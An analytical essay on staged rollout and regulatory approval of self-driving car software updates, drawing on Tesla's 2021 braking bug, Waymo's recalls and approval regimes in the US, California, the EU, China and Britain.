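On 23 October 2021, Tesla released a new version of Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise, to customers approved as testers. The next morning, Tesla learned that cars were braking sharply on highways for no reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms*. The software was calculating negative speeds for other vehicles and sounding false collision warnings. Tesla reported no crashes or injuries.

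Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that day that the company would temporarily return to the previous version. While engineers worked on a repair, Tesla also switched off automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning in the testers' cars. Many owners wrote on Twitter that nobody had told them and that they found out only from the dashboard menu. By 25 October, Tesla had sent a corrected version to 11,704 drivers.

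This case supports releasing updates in stages. If Tesla had sent the faulty version to a million cars, about 85 times as many drivers would have had it that night. The fault was evidently frequent, so a much smaller first group would probably have been enough to reveal it. If it appeared once in 20 vehicle-days, for example, 100 cars would have produced about five cases in a day.

The withdrawal shows that undoing an update can also be risky. For a weekend, drivers lacked two safety functions they may have thought they had. A company that removes a function should tell the driver before the next trip, especially if the car relies on the driver to react.

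### When private owners decide

A company that sells its cars cannot set a date by which every car will have the update. Suppose that each day 10 per cent of the remaining owners install it. About half the cars will have it after a week, but about 4.2 per cent will still lack it after a month, or 42,000 cars in a fleet of a million.

Some owners never install the update. If 2 per cent of two million cars never received it, 40,000 would keep the fault indefinitely. Every three days, they would add about as many unrepaired vehicle-days as Waymo's whole rollout of the hand-signal repair did. This comparison overstates the risk from private cars a little, because they drive far fewer hours a day than taxis and usually have a driver who can intervene.

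Private cars with the same update installed may still behave differently. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received the software remedy, NHTSA opened a query into whether it was adequate. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. A record of software versions alone would therefore not show how many cars had all the safeguards turned on.

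Owners can reasonably object to a manufacturer changing their car without asking, and Tesla's weekend without automatic braking supports that objection. But declining a safety repair also leaves pedestrians and other drivers at risk, which is a strong argument for limiting owners' choice. A manufacturer could let owners decide when to install a repair but switch off the faulty function if they miss a deadline, as long as the car is safe to drive without it.

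### The people outside the car

A staged rollout divides risk among people who have not agreed to it, because people near updated cars face any new fault while others still face the old one. If a company updates one city first, that city's pedestrians are exposed to new faults before anyone else. Spreading the first updated cars over several cities is fairer and gives better evidence, since a fault that appears only in fog could go unnoticed in Phoenix.

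People also learn what to expect from the cars around them. A police officer who has seen several Waymo cars stay stopped after a hand signal will expect the next one to do the same. During the rollout in autumn 2026, that car could still have been running the software that failed in May. Officers know that human drivers behave differently from one another, but they have reason to expect cars that look identical to behave alike.

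Printing the version number on the car would hardly help pedestrians, who have no time to read it and would not know what it meant. The company could more usefully warn the police and fire services. If officers had known that a stopped car might drive off when it lost sight of them, they could have kept crossing traffic from blocking its view or parked a vehicle in front of it. Such a warning would take hours to write and could protect people during the months before any car has the repair.

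## Who should approve an update, and on what evidence?

Waymo decided for itself when its software fix for handling police hand signals was ready. No American regulator had to approve it, and NHTSA received the recall notice 13 days after Waymo updated the last car.

Supporters of prior approval argue that new driving software makes a car a new product, even if nothing else about it has changed, so someone independent should check it before the car goes back on the road. A faulty update can reach thousands of cars overnight, and pedestrians cannot opt out of the risk. Bombarda and colleagues mention an update that made Jeep vehicles lose drive power. Waymo's August 2025 release led its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

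Others would let companies release updates without prior approval and have regulators step in when something goes wrong. They argue mainly that many updates fix a known danger, which would remain in vehicles on the road during a review.

A review prevents more collisions than it causes when

p × r × H > k × A

Here p is the chance that the update contains a new fault, r is the share of such faults that the review catches, and H is the number of collisions a fault would cause. The number of collisions the known hazard causes across the fleet each day is k, and A is the review's length in days.

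In the hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars from the previous section, a known hazard causes 0.04 collisions a day, and 5 per cent of updates contain a fault that would cause six collisions after a full release. A review that caught every fault would prevent an average of 0.3 collisions per update, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 7.5 days. Government reviews usually take longer. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, gives the agency 30 business days just to tell a company whether its application is complete. In those six weeks, the known hazard would cause about 1.7 collisions.

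An update that only adds a feature repairs no known hazard, so k is zero and delaying it does not reduce safety. When an update does repair a hazard, a company can bring k close to zero by keeping its cars away from that hazard during the review.

### United States: repair first, notify later

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The federal safety standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, not driving decisions, and a company can change its driving software without asking NHTSA. The company must report certain crashes to the agency and, according to Bloomberg's 2021 article *Tesla’s After-the-Fact ‘Recall’ of Software Update Upends Old Rules of the Road*, must report a known safety defect within five days.

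Companies often fix software before they issue the recall notice. The school-bus dates in the table come from dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026).

| Fault | Repair finished | Recall notice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, false braking | 25 October 2021 (sent out) | 29 October 2021 | 4 days |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 137 days |
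| Waymo, school buses | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 23 days |
| Waymo, police hand signals | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 13 days |

A company has considerable influence over when a weakness legally becomes a defect. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo called the collisions with gates and chains "an area for improvement" and said it had decided on the recall, months after the repair, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

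Sometimes manufacturers give no notice at all. In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot recognise stopped emergency vehicles, weeks after NHTSA began investigating crashes into police cars and fire engines. Tesla did not file a recall, and critics called the update a "shadow recall", Bloomberg reports.

No car went unrepaired because the notices were late. Mark Rosekind, a former head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg that an ordinary recall may never reach every car, whereas a wireless update can do so overnight. But he also asked who makes sure the update works. For more than four months after Waymo finished the repair in the gates case, outsiders could not examine it and other companies could not learn from it.

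Parts of the recall procedure also fit software badly. The law requires letters to owners, and Tesla planned to notify them by 28 December 2021 about a fault it had repaired in October. Waymo favours further talks about recall procedures for driving software that changes over time, according to Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Quicker electronic notices would be an easy improvement, but they would not justify letting companies notify NHTSA later.

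NHTSA can question a repair after its release, but it opened its query into Waymo's school-bus software almost a year after the update. Regulators therefore need timely data as well as legal powers to oversee updates after release.

Courts are another check. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) argues that they should treat a car's software as a separate component product. If a court considers only whether the car was defective when it left the factory, the maker can answer that its software was state of the art at the time. But if the court examines the software as later updated, the maker has a reason to keep repairing known weaknesses. The paper is about driver assistance, but its argument seems at least as strong for a car with no driver to share the blame. However, product liability claims generally require an injury, and none of the 16 collisions with gates and chains caused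 one.

### California: approval for a wider domain

California requires a company to get approval before it deploys driverless cars and before it makes certain changes. Under the state DMV's rules, a company must amend its permit before it adds a type of road, an area or a vehicle model. It must also do so before it raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, changes the hours of operation or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog. The company must submit an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, have driven at least 25,000 test miles across the intended domain.

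A new software release is not on the DMV's list of changes that need approval. A company whose permit covered only daytime driving would need approval to drive at night, but not to replace the model that predicts what pedestrians will do. The list may include changes such as driving on freeways or at night because the DMV can easily check for them. Under the same list, the release behind the school-bus violations would not have needed approval.

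The test miles are also weak evidence about injuries. If a car drives 25,000 miles without an injury crash, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 120 per million miles. This limit is about 32 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The miles do help find frequent faults, since a fault that appears every 5,000 miles would almost certainly turn up. For anything rarer, the DMV depends on the safety case, which it may ask outside experts to review.

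California's powers after release are stronger. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the agency can now limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that the DMV wanted these powers because the 2018 rules only let it suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars froze at junctions and got in the way of emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

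An earlier case shows how blunt the DMV's old power was. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the software of a Pony.ai test car, which hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code immediately, and the recall covered only three vehicles. But the DMV had withdrawn the company's permit and did not restore it until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver.

The DMV can now restrict a company immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and it lifts the restriction when the company's data show that the problem is resolved. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company's taxis continue on city streets.

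Another new rule may discourage companies from reporting defects early. It lets the DMV immediately suspend the permit for vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. A company that notifies NHTSA before it has a repair therefore risks a suspension that it might avoid by quietly repairing its cars first. The DMV does not have to use this power, and it could reduce the problem by promising leniency to companies that report early and restrict their cars until they are repaired.

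California requires manufacturers to prevent the driving system in a privately owned car from operating on public roads until the car has the available safety and map updates. This largely settles whether owners may decline a safety update.

### United Nations rules, Europe, China and Britain

Marko and colleagues contrast American self-certification with the European Union's system, in which a third party certifies vehicles. Under that system, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, so a later update can make the approval out of date.

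UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires a carmaker to hold a certificate for its update management system, the procedures by which it plans, records and delivers updates. Before each release, the carmaker has to assess whether the update affects anything the authority has approved. If so, it may need to have the approval extended first. Otherwise, it records its reasons and can release the update. The authority therefore audits how the carmaker makes this decision, but does not test the driving behaviour of every new version. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

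The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation specifically for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It will require manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case for the vehicle. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules create a shared method for validating such vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) numbers the regulation 185 and lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles it covers.

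The United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notice on 30 July. Member countries of the underlying agreement have six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will take effect in every member country that has not objected or opted out.

The United States and China do not belong to that agreement, but they take part in another, for which the UN has prepared a parallel text. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the text's requirements, which include virtual, track and road tests before deployment and monitoring and reporting afterwards. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the new rules are the start of an evolving framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

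China relies more on prior approval. Since 2022, its industry ministry has required carmakers to file updates in advance and to obtain approval for those that affect automated driving at Level 3 or above. A mandatory national standard for software updates has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how its cars drive, and ministers can change or suspend the authorisation. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and the government plans to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

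| Place | Before a new software release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No approval | Crash reports, recalls, queries about repairs |
| California | Approval only if listed permit terms change | Targeted restrictions or suspension |
| European Union | Approval if the update affects an approved function | Authorities can withdraw approval |
| China | Filing, and approval for Level 3 and above | Recalls |
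| Britain | Detailed rules still to come | Changes to the authorisation, or suspension |

None of these systems has shown that it catches more bad updates than the others, since no authority publishes how many it has stopped.

### Do miles driven with the old software count?

The driving record a company cites when it seeks approval for an update comes from earlier software. Waymo drove 271 million miles up to June 2026, none of them with the software it will release next.

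If all the miles driven on earlier software counted, a company could install an untested program and claim a long safety record for it. But a company that updated often could hardly prove anything if none of them counted. To show that a certain type of serious crash occurs less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without one. That would take 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, about 50 days, and the next release might arrive before then.

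Conservative Bayesian inference offers a compromise. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with beliefs about how likely each possible crash rate is, and updates them as evidence comes in. The conservative version needs only a partial belief, such as being 90 per cent sure that the rate is below some low figure, and assumes the least favourable crash rates that fit this belief.

Let θ be the confidence, before any driving, that the new version's rate is no higher than a low figure ε. Let p be the highest acceptable rate. After n miles without a crash, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is at least

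θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The least favourable assumption is that good software has a rate of exactly ε and bad software has a rate just above p. Barely unacceptable software is the hardest to rule out, because much worse software would soon crash.

Miles driven by the old version can support the starting belief, θ. Suppose the old version drove 300 million miles without this type of crash, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below one per 100 million miles, and engineers are also 95 per cent sure that the update made nothing worse. If the two judgements are independent, θ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. The table shows how many crash-free miles the new version then needs for 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below one per 10 million miles.

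| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 2 million |
| 95 per cent | 8 million |
| 80 per cent | 20 million |
| 60 per cent | 30 million |

At 95 per cent, the old version's record reduces the miles the new version must drive by nearly three quarters, but at 60 per cent the new version must drive as many miles as one with no history.

The weak point is the engineers' confidence in the update, which an optimistic company can set as high as it likes. The company's record of past releases would be a better basis. If five of its last 100 releases had made something important worse, 95 per cent would be a fair estimate of the chance that the next one won't, although the true share of bad releases could easily be as high as 10 per cent. No operator seems to have published this count. An approver should ask for it, and should also check that the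 miles driven on the old software came from similar roads and weather.

Even 8 million miles are far more than a company can drive with human operators before a release. The hypothetical fleet would cover that distance in about 13 days of normal service, so most of this evidence has to come from cars that are already driving with the new software. Whoever approves an update beforehand can therefore test for frequent faults and examine the company's reasoning, but cannot confirm that a serious fault is rare.

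### What the update could have changed

Change-impact analysis is the usual way to justify confidence that an update made nothing worse. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list every component, rule and map layer that the update changes.
2. They trace which other parts of the software use the outputs of the changed ones.
3. They find the claims in the safety case that depend on any of these parts.
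4. They repeat the tests behind those claims and keep the old evidence for the rest.

Marko and colleagues conclude that a car also needs some form of recertification after an update, because a repair can have side effects on functions that engineers have already proven.

For Waymo's August 2025 release, engineers should have used the second step to trace the new predictions to the old rule against blocking priority vehicles. They would then have known to test the rule again, with buses among the vehicles that could be waiting. The analysis alone would not have shown that a car might leave a stopped school bus.

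The method works best when the software has clear boundaries between its parts. Retraining a model can change its outputs in any scene, so everything that uses those outputs needs new tests. If a single model turns camera images into a path, each retraining puts nearly all the old evidence about driving behaviour in doubt.

An approver can also reasonably insist on the full set of simulated tests, including those that seem unaffected by the update, and let engineers be selective only with slow and expensive tests, such as track tests. The method for skipping tests that Bombarda and colleagues tested saved at most about 3.3 hours per update on average, and when it saved that much, it missed about a fifth of the failures. That saving is hardly worth the risk when a rollout takes two weeks.

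The safety case must then be revised to match. The next table illustrates this for a hypothetical update that replaces only the prediction model.

| Claim | Old evidence | Status after the update |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes stop the car within a stated distance | Track tests | Still valid |
| The software detects a school bus's stop arm | Labelled images and road tests | Still valid |
| The car stays stopped while the arm is out | Replays and road miles | Engineers have to repeat the tests |
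| The injury rate is below the human rate | Miles driven with earlier releases | Partly valid, and new miles have to confirm it |

A reviewer can check such a table much faster than a whole new safety case, and can see which old evidence the company wants to keep. The main risk is that engineers mark a claim as unaffected because they overlooked a connection between it and the update. The reviewer should therefore retest a few randomly chosen claims that were marked as unaffected.

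### Which changes could go quickly

The evidence supports different rules for different updates, depending on what each one could make worse. The following division is one possibility.

| Change | Evidence before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter operating restriction | A check that cars can still park or return to the depot | The company, with notice the same day |
| Map correction | Simulated drives on the affected roads | The company, which keeps a record |
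| Hotfix for a known hazard | All simulated regression tests, and replays of similar cases | The company, with notice at release and fuller proof by a deadline |
| New prediction or planning model | Revised safety case, silent running, and tests chosen by outsiders | An independent assessor, before the full rollout |
| End of a restriction | Proof that the repair covers the whole hazard | The regulator |

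A tighter restriction can come before a repair because it takes effect within hours and leaves time to review the repair carefully. California already asks for data before it lifts a restriction. A new prediction model needs more evidence because it can affect almost every manoeuvre, and delaying it does less harm if it is not an urgent repair.

Restrictions can also cause harm. A taxi barred from the freeway has to drive on city streets, where it meets more pedestrians and cyclists. A sudden order to withdraw can leave cars stuck in traffic, as happened in San Francisco during the power cut. A company should therefore estimate where the displaced miles will go, but this takes only an hour or two.

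Companies might also describe large changes as hotfixes to avoid the assessor. The amount of new code is a poor measure of how much an update changes a car's behavior. Waymo's school-bus hotfix only removed one priority, yet it could in principle have made cars slower to make way for an ambulance. A better test is to run the old and new software on the same recordings and count how often their plans differ, with separate counts for school buses, emergency vehicles, roadworks and other sensitive situations. An update that changes many plans outside its stated purpose would go to the assessor. This test would still miss some harmful changes, since the recordings may not include the situations where the two versions differ.

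The most serious objection to prior approval is that the reviewer may know less than the company. Despite having all its own data, Waymo did not recognise the school-bus fault during several weeks of staged release. An official who read Waymo's documents would probably have missed it too, and approval might have led the public to trust the update more than it deserved. An assessor would have had a much better chance of finding the fault by testing the car with a school bus in front of it, stop arm extended, and an impatient driver behind the car. Approval is worth the delay mainly when it includes tests that the company did not design.

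Finally, a deadline for fuller proof works only if there is a penalty for missing it. Restricting the hours a company's cars may operate, as California can, would be suitable. Under such a rule in Texas, Waymo could still have released its school-bus hotfix as quickly as it did in November 2025. If Waymo had then missed the deadline for proof, its cars would have had to stay off Austin's roads while school buses were running, as the school district had asked.
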